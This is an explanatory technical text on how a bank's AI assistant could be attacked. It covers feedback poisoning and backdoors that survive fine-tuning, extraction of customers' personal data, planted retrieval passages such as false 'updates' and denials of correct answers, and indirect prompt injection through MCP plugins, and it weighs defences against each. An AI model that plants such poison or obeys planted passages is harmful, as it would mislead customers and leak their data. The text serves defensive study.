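Suppose an attacker uses the coin trick to get the assistant to promise refunds that the policy forbids. If the false promise appears half the time, 200 chats produce 100 of them, and the attacker gives each a thumbs-up. These 100 chats are about 0.1% of the month's 100,000. But the bank trains only on rated chats, and if *k* of them are planted and *n* are honest, the attacker's share is

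*k* / (*n* + *k*) = 100 / (2,000 + 100) = 4.8%

If the bank instead keeps its rated chats for a year and trains on all of them, the share of planted chats falls to 100 in 24,100, or 0.4%, provided the attacker stops after the first 100. An attacker who plants 100 chats every month accounts for 1,200 of 25,200 after a year, which is 4.8% again.

Even the lower share may not protect the bank. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment with financial news, 100 planted votes among 10,000 ordinary ones still led to 73% false choices. They suggest that the planted votes all push the weights in one direction, while ordinary votes are about other subjects and so do not counteract them. In the 250-document experiment, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share. However, a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create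 a backdoor that worked on every kind of request, a more ambitious goal than a false promise about fees.

The figure of 0.4% also assumes that every training run starts from the same model, but the bank starts each run from the model in service. The planted chats make up 4.8% of the April training data. The May data contains none of them, but the May run starts with weights they have already changed.

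Later clean training may weaken a backdoor without removing it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted a backdoor in a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It worked every time at first and 70% of the time after clean fine-tuning on the same task. When they instead chose trigger words for which the backdoor and the normal task required similar weight changes, clean training reinforced the backdoor, and it still worked every time. Choosing such words requires access to the model's internals, which the bank's customers don't have, so the 70% result is the better guide to the risk from customers. Techniques that help a model keep old skills, such as mixing earlier examples into each run, can also preserve a backdoor.

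### When clean data strengthens poison

Clean data can even make an attack work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

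Their explanation is that the planted examples always combine the name with the number task, so training could link German to either of them. It tends to choose the task, which makes up more of the input, and ordinary questions do not involve lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only thing that separates the two sets. A simple statistical model gives the strength of the backdoor as

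*L* = 1 / (1 + *b*/*p* + *b*/(*a* + *qm*))

where *p* is the number of planted examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones. The constants *a* and *b* represent the resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 planted examples, *L* is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching examples. If the clean data is unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3% however much of it there is.

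Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments. Planting old-fashioned bird names for Michael made the model answer like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time, and adding clean examples with modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. A small image classifier trained on wrongly labelled digits with a white patch misread other patched digits 9.8% of the time. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added correctly labelled digits without the patch.

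The effect needs a trigger that appears only in the planted examples. In the German experiment, it also needed about 500 of these examples, five times as many as the bank's attacker planted. The language models were small, and the researchers wrote the poison instead of submitting it as feedback. Still, the bank's honest chats about fees are the kind of closely matching data that strengthened the backdoor. If a trial model trained only on a suspicious batch seems harmless, the batch could still be harmful when combined with the other training data, so the bank's engineers need to test it in the full mixture.

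### Filters, limits and robust aggregation

The bank should search its rated chats for coin tosses and similar games, but an attacker can easily reword the request. The reply is harder to filter because it is an ordinary sentence about fees. The bank could compare each promise in a highly rated reply with its policy documents. This would catch a false refund rule but not a gradual change in tone, which no document contradicts.

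Small filtering errors can also do great damage, even without an attacker. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small shopping assistants every night on the attempts that a second model judged users had liked. In the judge's own tests, one version mistook only 2.9% of negative reactions for approval. But with simulated users who reacted politely to failures, it accepted enough bad examples that three of the five assistants collapsed. In another setting, where customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their task, 80% of the accepted examples were failures for which customers had thanked it. Bank customers often can't tell whether an explanation of a fee is correct either, so even an honest thumbs-up is weak evidence that the reply was correct.

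A limit per account is simpler. If the bank uses at most two rated chats per customer each month, only two of the attacker's 100 chats enter the dataset, and getting all 100 in would take 50 accounts. Those would be hard to obtain because the bank checks its customers' identities. The same limit would achieve much less for a free online service that asks only for an email address. The limit also requires the operator to keep some link between chats and customers, such as a random code.

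Robust aggregation combines contributions in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones. The bank could divide its customers at random into ten groups, fine-tune a copy of the model on each group's chats, and take the median change for every weight. If nine copies raise a weight by 0.1 and the tenth raises it by 5, the mean is 0.59 but the median is still 0.1. A single attacker's chats would all fall into one group, so he would lose most of his influence. However, the method needs ten training runs, each on only a tenth of the data. It may also discard something true that few customers know, such as the first reports of a new fraud.

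Taking the median of the votes themselves would help much less. It works when many people rate the same answer, but most chats are unique, so there may be no honest votes to outweigh a planted one.

An operator can also reduce the influence of votes on training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat service whose developers built models to predict users' reactions but found the predictions too biased to train on directly. For instance, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant was thanking them and saying goodnight. The developers therefore used the predictions only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers. If the bank did the same, a planted vote would have to outweigh other measures of quality before it could affect the model's weights.

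The limit per account offers the most protection for the least effort of these measures, because Hillel and colleagues' attack depends on one person casting a hundred votes or more. It doesn't protect confidentiality, since two chats are enough to put a customer's details into the dataset.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store it in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that data. Cooper (2026) stresses the difference in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, because people cannot always extract what a model has memorised. Researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, since a shorter match may be a coincidence. Phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter, so tests with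 personal data need a comparison with similar details that were never in the training data.

Membership inference asks only whether a particular record was in the training data. A model usually has a lower loss on text it has trained on, so an attacker can look for this difference:

gap = average loss on unseen records − average loss on training records

If the bank fine-tuned a separate model on chats with customers who had missed loan payments, an attacker who could show that someone's chat was in the dataset would learn that the person had missed payments, even without extracting any of the chat's text.

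### How often a secret has to appear

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They trained four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with LoRA, going through the data three times. They then gave each model the text that came before a planted address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

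Repetition greatly increased leakage, but the amount varied widely between models. Llama-3.2-1B leaked 16.4% of the secrets that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma-3-1B leaked almost none at ten appearances and 61.7% at fifty. VaultGemma-1B's developers had used a privacy method throughout pre-training, yet after ordinary fine-tuning the model leaked 45.8% of the secrets that appeared fifty times, which shows the risk of relying on a vendor's protection.

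Membership scores poorly predicted which secrets would be extracted. The best of the three scores that Noor and colleagues tried ranked an extracted secret above an unextracted one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A bank that wants to know whether strangers can recover its customers' details has to try to extract them.

Another experiment suggests that repetition matters less when personal details appear only in the input. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 real discharge summaries from a German hospital. They trained models to write follow-up plans, so patients' names appeared only in the input, not in the plans the models learned to write. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models output names.

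Exact recoveries were rare. Given the 50 tokens before a name, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced one name correctly, both before and after fine-tuning. Given the name's first letter as well, it was right 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but with only 15 different names in each case. Szep and colleagues also counted outputs that matched any name in the dataset and found thousands. Many of these matches reveal little about a particular patient, since the model also produced thousands before fine-tuning.

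The bank's training program computes the loss only on the assistant's replies. An address that a customer types is input, but if the assistant answers "I have sent the form to" followed by the address, the model also learns to write it. The bank can lower the risk by masking personal details in the replies it trains on. It should mask them in customers' messages too, since details that appeared only in the input sometimes leaked.

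### Fine-tuning can bring back older data

Fine-tuning can also make it easier to extract data from a model's earlier training. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, an American company whose internal emails are public. The model then gave the correct address for 69.9% of the other people they asked about. Before fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards recovered none of the addresses.

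This figure probably overstates how much the model had memorised, because many Enron addresses follow a pattern guessable from the name. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL in a similar way, it gave 35.19% of all addresses correctly but only 3.71% of those outside Enron's domain. That lower rate is still about twenty times the rate before fine-tuning.

The attacker in that study needed a few real records to start with. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by having the model generate candidate pairs, then fine-tuning it on those to which it assigned the highest probability. Recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. In one comparison, the additional training raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the private records but did not raise it in a matched model that had not, so the gain was not just from better guessing.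 The method worked much less well when the links between names and details were random.

Tests on larger commercial models have used books instead of personal records. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then reproduced passages from books outside the fine-tuning data, including one of more than 460 words. The paper also reports that they reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper rejects that measure because it counts matches of only five words and because the summaries may have contained some of the text. The criticism is convincing, but Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction, and they show that fine-tuning can expose older training data in large models.

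The bank's customers cannot fine-tune its model, so these attacks are open mainly to employees, contractors and anyone who steals the weights. The attacks also give the bank a reason to repeat its extraction tests after each monthly run, because a detail from March that nobody could extract in April may become easier to extract after later training.

### Access rights disappear in the weights

The bank can check who is asking before it releases a file from a document store, but ANSSI points out that no such check is possible for training data. The weights have no separate section for each customer, and the application uses the same weights for everyone. It can refuse to show Ms Sato's loan file to Mr Brown, but if the model has learned a detail from her chats, the application cannot keep that detail out of the computation that answers him. An output filter may catch an account number but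 will probably miss a description of her circumstances.

ANSSI therefore advises operators to assume that anyone who can use a model could obtain its training data, and to train it only on data that its users are allowed to see. Taken strictly, this advice would stop the bank from training a shared model on its customers' private chats. The bank could remove all personal information from the chats before training on them, but ANSSI warns that attackers can sometimes recover the original information even from anonymised or synthetic data.

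Separate adapters are a partial solution. The bank could train one LoRA adapter on internal chats and load it only for staff, which would keep those chats out of the model that customers use. But everyone within each group would still share the same weights. An adapter for every customer would solve that, but most customers have too few chats to train one.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method *M* satisfies it with parameters *ε* and *δ* if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible resulting models,

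*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · *P*(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

The smaller *ε* and *δ* are, the less difference a record can make. Suppose that without Ms Sato's chat, training has a one in a million chance of producing a model that reveals her address. With *ε* = 5 and *δ* = 0.00001, including the chat can raise this to at most about 158 in a million, because the chance can be multiplied by up to *e*⁵, which is about 148, and *δ* can add another 10 in a million.

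At each training step, the usual method calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size (clipping). It then adds random noise to the sum of these changes, which makes it hard to tell from the result whether a particular example contributed.

With differential privacy at *ε* = 5, Noor and colleagues' attacks recovered no secrets in 9,600 attempts, even among those that appeared fifty times. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed extraction in Llama-3.2-1B, but in Gemma-3-1B it raised the share of secrets recovered at fifty appearances from 61.7% to 83.3%. The table shows how full differential privacy affected accuracy in sorting news stories into four topics and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

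| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, private | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4% is no better than guessing. Gemma-2-2B lost much less. Larger models may also lose less, but these tests cannot show that. In the hospital experiment, differential privacy reduced matches with any name in the dataset by more than 60%, but training was unstable and results varied from run to run.

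The bank also has to decide what counts as one record. If each chat is a record, the guarantee weakens quickly for a customer with many chats, since the factor for 20 chats is *e*^(20*ε*) instead of *e*^*ε*. To protect whole customers, the bank has to clip each customer's combined contribution. The method also formally limits the effect of one planted chat, but for the same reason, the limit for 100 planted chats is far too loose to be a useful defence against poisoning.

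Training on the same chat repeatedly weakens its privacy guarantee. If the bank uses each chat in only one monthly run, the chat's *ε* stays at 5. If it keeps chats for a year and uses each in twelve runs, simply adding the values gives 60, although more careful accounting gives a lower total. Keeping more data dilutes poison in some cases, but each additional run on the same chat is another chance to leak it.

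### Deleting a customer's data

If Ms Sato asks the bank in mid-September to delete her chats from March, staff can remove them from the log and the dataset in minutes. But the bank trained a model on those chats on 1 April and has since built five more models from it. Each training step changed many weights based on a batch of 32 chats, and every later step started from the weights that earlier steps had produced. Staff therefore can't remove the effect of her chats by deleting a particular set of weights.

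To remove the direct effect of her chats completely, the bank would have to restore the model from before 1 April and repeat the six monthly runs without those chats. Even then, an indirect trace might remain, because the bank also trained on some of the replies that models influenced by her chats gave to customers between April and September.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation. Szep and colleagues tested one method that trains the finished model to give a lower probability to the words it should forget, and another that trains it to prefer text with the personal details masked. Both balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy did, but the results depended on the quality and number of examples the researchers supplied.

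It is difficult to confirm that unlearning has worked. If the bank asks the model for Ms Sato's address and does not get it, a different prompt might still recover it. Li and colleagues cite research in which later fine-tuning brought back information that unlearning had apparently removed. Their own attack became much weaker after one form of unlearning, so the outcome depends on both the attack and the unlearning method. A bank that fine-tunes every month would have to test again after each run.

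If the bank retrains from the vendor's model every month on all the chats it has kept, it can drop poisoned chats and also handle deletion requests more easily. Ms Sato would wait at most a month for a model trained without her chats. Older checkpoints would still contain what the earlier models learned, and the bank has a reason to keep them, because it may need to restore one quickly after a poisoning attack. It can keep only the last few and delete the rest on a fixed date, since it can rebuild a clean model from the remaining chats if it discovers an attack later.

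## How retrieval brings outside text to the model, and how it is attacked

For each question, the bank's application picks a few passages from thousands of documents. An attacker can change the answer by planting a passage that the application picks, and a poorly designed search can show one customer another customer's file.

### From document to context

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides retrieval into an indexing phase, before anyone asks a question, and a query phase.

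During indexing, the application splits each document into chunks, perhaps a few hundred characters long. An embedding model, which is a separate and usually smaller network, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks about similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The application stores each vector in an index with a link to the chunk's text.

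When a customer asks a question, the embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*. The application compares it with the vector *d* of each chunk, often by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), where *q* · *d* = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + …

Here |*q*| and |*d*| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The application then places the highest-scoring chunks, often the top five, in the context.

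Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three. Suppose a customer asks about the refund limit and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Text in the index | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's refund policy | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| A page about branch opening hours | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 | 0.36 |
| A planted passage with a false limit | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 + 0.36 + 0 | 1 |

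All these vectors have length 1, so dividing by their lengths does not change the scores. If the application retrieves only one passage, it retrieves the planted one. If it retrieves two, the model receives both limits and could use either in its answer. The score measures how close a passage is to the question, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is true.

Some systems leave out the division and use the dot product *q* · *d* alone, which gives longer vectors an advantage. A passage with the vector (0, 3, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 but a dot product of 1.8, higher than the policy's 0.96. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) found in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that embedding models designed for the dot product were more vulnerable than those designed for cosine similarity.

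Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each top candidate and then reorders the candidates. It is slower than comparing vectors but better at recognising a passage that answers the question.

### Who can write to the sources

Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, identify two trust boundaries in retrieval. Text crosses the first when an outside document enters the store, where it can remain for years, and the second when a retrieved passage enters the model's prompt.

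An outsider needs a stolen password or a dishonest employee to alter the bank's policy documents, but anyone can publish a web page.

Even the bank's internal store can include text written by outsiders, such as card companies' rules, insurers' brochures and letters from customers. Customers can also write to it if the application saves its own answers there. The bank therefore needs to record who wrote each document and can't treat them all as equally reliable.

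### The two conditions for a successful attack

To work, a planted passage must be retrieved and must sway the model's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) used a separate piece of text for each purpose. They began the passage with the target question so that it would be retrieved, then added about 30 words, written by GPT-4, to support a false answer. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the added text was a short account of Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI. They checked whether a model given only the added text would repeat the false answer, and if it did not, they had GPT-4 write another version. Getting a version that worked took fewer than three attempts on average.

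They chose 100 questions from each of three standard collections, whose document stores held 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. They planted five passages for each question, and the application retrieved five. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a Google model, gave the false answer.

| What the attacker planted | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
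| The false text alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| The question followed by the false text | 97% | 99% | 91% |

The application always retrieved the bare question, but the question rarely misled the model. The false text usually misled the model when the application retrieved it, but the application retrieved it much less reliably in two of the collections.

The size of the store gave little protection, because a planted passage competes only with the few texts closest to the question. However, the setup strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the exact wording of each question. Five planted passages could also fill all five places in the context, leaving the model no true text to compare them with.

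### Attacks on whole topics and on opinions

An attacker who wants to mislead the bank's customers about refunds cannot predict how each of them will phrase the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack avoids this problem by targeting a whole topic. It adds about 100 tokens of near-nonsense to a message such as "Voldemort was right all along!" These tokens are chosen to move the passage's vector towards the average vector of many questions about Harry Potter.

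For each of eight topics, they planted ten such passages among 8.8 million and tested them with questions they had not used to design the passages. For six of nine embedding models, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for more than half of the questions on average. The attack was much weaker when the questions did not share a topic. With most models, it then reached the top ten for only 5–20% of questions, even with 100 planted passages.

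The method requires the embedding model's weights, but many systems use open models that anyone can download. A filter for unnatural text caught the basic version, but versions adapted to read more naturally kept most of their success. The main experiments measured only how highly the passages ranked, so they do not show how often a language model's answers would rely on them.

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an attack that promotes a chosen opinion and does not need the embedding model's weights. They told the assistant to copy out the passages it had received and used them to train an imitation of its search system. They used this imitation to find short phrases that would raise a document's rank, then added the phrases to documents that already argued for the chosen opinion.

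The test covered 30 controversial topics and altered between 3 and 10 documents in a collection of about 500,000. The attack changed the opinion in the answer roughly 40–50% of the time with three older open models. It succeeded 53% of the time with Llama 3 and the embedding model Contriever, but 30–40% of the time with a newer one from the Qwen series. In some cases it moved the answer the other way.

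These documents may contain no false statements, so fact-checking would not reveal the attack. For example, if customers ask the bank's assistant whether a fixed-rate or variable-rate mortgage is better, a broker could promote accurate articles that favour the type that pays the broker a higher commission.

### One passage against newer models

*PoisonedRAG* needed five passages for its best results, but later attacks use only one. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five such attacks on eight models. From each of the same three collections, it used 100 questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the collections for three of the models.

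| How the planted passage presents the false answer | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a plain statement | 61–73% | 40–66% | 30–46% |
| With invented expert sources | 81–87% | 57–72% | 29–47% |
| As a direct instruction | 41–57% | 91–99% | 53–57% |
| As an update to older information | 70–85% | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| With a denial of the correct answer | 86–94% | 62–77% | 31–44% |

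The paper's own contribution was to have the passage deny the correct answer. In one example, where the correct answer is 23, the passage states that a season of a television series has 24 episodes and claims that sources giving 23 counted a two-part finale as one. Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 17 percentage points across four models.

GPT-5.5 resisted most of the attacks better than GPT-5.2 but was still vulnerable to false updates. That attack is a variant of one from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which also limits the attacker to one text per question. The attack is hard for the bank to block because a real policy change looks the same. A model that ignored "the limit is now $500, and the earlier figure of $50 is out of date" would also ignore a genuine announcement.

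These percentages are probably too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any response that contained the false answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested Llama-3-8B with one planted passage. Of 100 responses, 60 contained the false answer, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about another 9. Zou and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they checked their results by hand, perhaps because their model usually received only planted passages, so there was no disagreement to discuss.

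A small test in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also found large differences between models. Of 15 attacks, 7 succeeded against GPT-5.3, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. With so few attempts, the gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could easily be due to chance.

### Where the attacks fail

Many experiments test attacks on an unrealistically simple search system. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the *PoisonedRAG* attack on a system that splits documents into chunks and uses a reranker. The attack's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17% across six language models. Splitting can separate the copied question from the false answer, and the reranker ranks chunks higher if they make sense alone.

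They then designed an attack for this kind of system, repeating the whole false claim in each part of the document so any chunk could mislead the model. It succeeded about 90% of the time. In their main tests, the attacker had a reranker similar to the target's, which is realistic if the bank uses a popular open one. Chunking and reranking would therefore protect the bank from a copied attack but not from someone who had studied its type of system.

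### Defences against planted passages

Researchers have published much more about attacks than about defences. Of the 43 publications that Nouyep and colleagues analysed, 31 were about attacks and 9 about defences. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five defences, and the table shows how often the false update still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–91% | 66–83% | 70–85% |
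| Reword the question before searching | 74–94% | 61–84% | 61–86% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical | 16–37% | 19–45% | 62–81% |
| Filter out passages that seem inconsistent | 69–74% | 59–62% | 67–78% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 12–33% | 10–29% | 16–37% |
| Compare the passages with the model's own knowledge | 4–8% | 52–77% | 45–58% |

Voting was the most consistent. It works when several passages independently give the true answer, which is common for facts about the world but not for a bank's own rules. If only the refund policy states the limit, one planted passage produces a tie. If the bank repeats the limit in two other documents, the correct limit wins three votes to one, but an attacker who plants four passages can outvote it.

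GPT-5.2's own knowledge protected it very well, but the questions were about public facts, many of which a large model learns in pre-training. A vendor's model will not have learned the bank's current refund limit, so this defence would probably help the bank much less.

A warning in the prompt can even do harm. When Dahal and Xiong told Llama-3-8B to be careful with unreliable evidence, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA. The same experiment suggests that the table understates the benefit of the consistency filter. Their version of the filter cut the number of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35 to 11, although the usual count of false answers stayed at 60.

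Other filters try to recognise planted text before it reaches the model. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. It stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none that used five. A single planted passage stands out among four normal ones, but when all five are planted, there are no normal passages to compare them with.

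Kumar and Sahaym found in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) that a filter may only be detecting the copied question at the start of each planted passage. When they deleted the question, the application still retrieved 93% of the passages, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. They also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the setting in use. That rate matters because a filter can catch every attack by rejecting every document. RAGuard wrongly rejected about 10% of genuine documents. If those errors are independent, the bank would lose at least one of five good passages for 41% of questions (1 − 0.9⁵).

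Source ranking is better suited to the bank's own rules, because it depends on who wrote a passage, not how it reads. If the application multiplies the score of every web page by 0.9, the planted passage in the earlier example drops from 1 to 0.9, below the policy's 0.96. The application might still include both passages, so it is safer to search only documents that authorised staff maintain when a question is about the bank's own fees. This restriction fails if an attacker gains editing rights, and it can't help with subjects the bank has no documents about. There is little evidence on how well trust in sources works in practice. None of the defences in Kumar and Sahaym's survey kept a trust score for each source with a defined way to update it from feedback.

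Citations help people spot a false answer after the model has given it. The application should add the title, date and link from its own records, since a model can write a wrong reference. A customer who sees that a refund limit came from an unknown website has a reason to doubt it, and staff who investigate a complaint can see which page to block. But a correct citation to a planted page shows only where the claim came from, not whether it is true. References inside the retrieved passage are even weaker evidence, because attackers can invent official records to make a false claim convincing.

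The bank should start with the strict source rule and use voting for questions that depend on the open web. It can add filters and warnings after testing them on its own model and documents.

### Leaks from the document store

Suppose the bank adds customers' loan files to the store so that the assistant can answer questions about repayments. The application searches with its own account, which can read every file. If Mr Brown asks about late payments on a loan, the closest passage may come from Ms Sato's file. An instruction in the prompt to keep other customers' details private is weak protection, because the model has already received those details. Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT, with web search on, would copy its retrieved text word for word when they asked. The bank should therefore assume a customer can read anything the application puts in the context.

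The application needs to check the logged-in customer's permissions before it searches. Every chunk must carry the permissions of the document it came from, and the index must change when those permissions do. If the application takes the five best passages from the whole store and then removes the forbidden ones, the customer may get no answer even though the sixth-best passage was one they could see. They may also infer from the missing answer that the store contains something on the subject.

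An attacker may only want to know whether the store holds a particular document. For example, a man might have a copy of a letter that his business partner may have sent to the bank. He asks the bank's assistant about details that appear only in the letter, and accurate answers suggest that the bank has it. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists two papers from 2025 on this kind of membership inference, and in both the attackers could only send the system questions. Nouyep and colleagues cite work in which attackers used harmless-looking questions to extract stored knowledge, so a filter that looks for suspicious requests would not be enough.

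A permission check before the search stops both kinds of leak from files the customer isn't allowed to see, because those files can't affect the answer. It doesn't protect documents that the assistant uses for all customers, such as internal notes on how the bank spots fraudulent refund claims. Those notes should be in a separate store that the customer assistant can't search. The index also needs protection. Palanisamy and colleagues warn that the vectors and the log of past questions can reveal sensitive information even if the documents are secure.

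### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Nouyep and colleagues cite research showing that retrieval moves the risk of exposure from the training data to the retrieved data. This is usually an improvement for the bank, because documents can have access controls.

| | Fine-tuning on customers' chats | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| How soon an attack takes effect | After the next monthly run | As soon as the search can find the planted passage |
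| How much text the attacker needs | Dozens to hundreds of examples in most experiments | As little as one passage |
| Which answers it can change | Potentially any, in ways that are hard to predict | Answers to questions that retrieve the passage |
| Whether the bank can restrict information to some customers | Only with separate models or adapters | Yes, with a permission check for each document |

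If Ms Sato asks the bank to delete her loan file, staff can remove the document, its chunks and vectors, and any saved copies the same day, without the retraining that deleting her chats requires. Corrections are just as quick if the application updates the index right away. If it updates the index only at night, a false refund limit that staff correct at nine in the morning can mislead customers all day.

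Retrieval is not safer in every respect. A planted web page can influence a model within seconds of appearing in the search results, which leaves staff no time to find it first. Retrieval can also make a model's output less safe without an attacker. Nouyep and colleagues cite an experiment in which 8 of 11 models produced more unsafe output with retrieval, even when the documents were safe.

The bank should therefore keep customers' details and changing rules in documents with access controls, and use fine-tuning mainly for the assistant's tone and the form of its answers. It should allow web search only for questions that its own documents don't cover. Even then, if the assistant has already repeated a false page's claims in chats that the bank uses for training, deleting or blocking the page won't fully repair the system.

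## How plugins let the model act, and how they are attacked

If the bank's assistant had only retrieval, a planted web page could make it mislead a customer. Because the assistant also has email and refund plugins, the page could also make it send an email or pay out money.

### A plugin call, step by step

A language model only produces text, so the application has to turn some of that text into actions. Before a chat begins, the application places a description of each available action in the context. For the refund plugin, the description might include the name "pay_refund", a sentence about when to use it, and the values it needs (an account number and an amount).

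When a refund seems appropriate, the model writes a request instead of a reply to the customer. The request contains the action's name and those values. The application recognises the format and sends the request to the payment system, using an account that the bank created for the assistant. The payment system pays the refund and returns a result, such as "$30 paid". The application adds the result to the context, and the model then writes another request or a reply.

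The permissions of the assistant's account limit how much damage an attack can do. If the assistant can refund any amount to anyone, so can a stranger whose text steers the model. The payment system receives a valid request from an authorised account, with no record of what the model read before writing it.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write separate code for each connection between an application and a service. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), MCP has become the de facto standard. TechInformed reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot are among the products that have adopted it.

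Under MCP, each service offers its actions, or tools, through a program called a server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an application can ask a server for a list of its tools, which gives each tool's name, description and required values. To use a tool, the application sends the tool's name and the values, and the server returns a result.

The fifth and current version of the standard came out on 28 July 2026. That day, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced that developers download the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Claude's directory of connections lists more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

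In the new version, every request carries all the information the server needs, so the two sides no longer open a session first. A server that must remember something between calls, such as a half-finished refund, can give the model a reference number to send back next time. That number passes through the model's context, where text from an untrusted source could lead the model to send a different one. The specification therefore advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to access whatever the number refers to.

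A server can also ask the user for confirmation by returning a result marked "input required". The application then repeats the call with the user's answer. Each request names the tool in its header, so a bank could block a particular tool at the edge of its network without reading the whole message.

MCP leaves most safety decisions to the people who use it. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but does not require it. In May 2026, the NSA criticised the protocol for making authorisation optional and found that many implementations had no authentication at all. The July version tightened the login process, but this does not help implementations without one.

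### Instructions and data in one stream

The bank's instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved web page all reach the model in one context. The application can label each part, but the labels are also text, and nothing in the computation forces the model to treat the web page only as information. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that the application will fetch.

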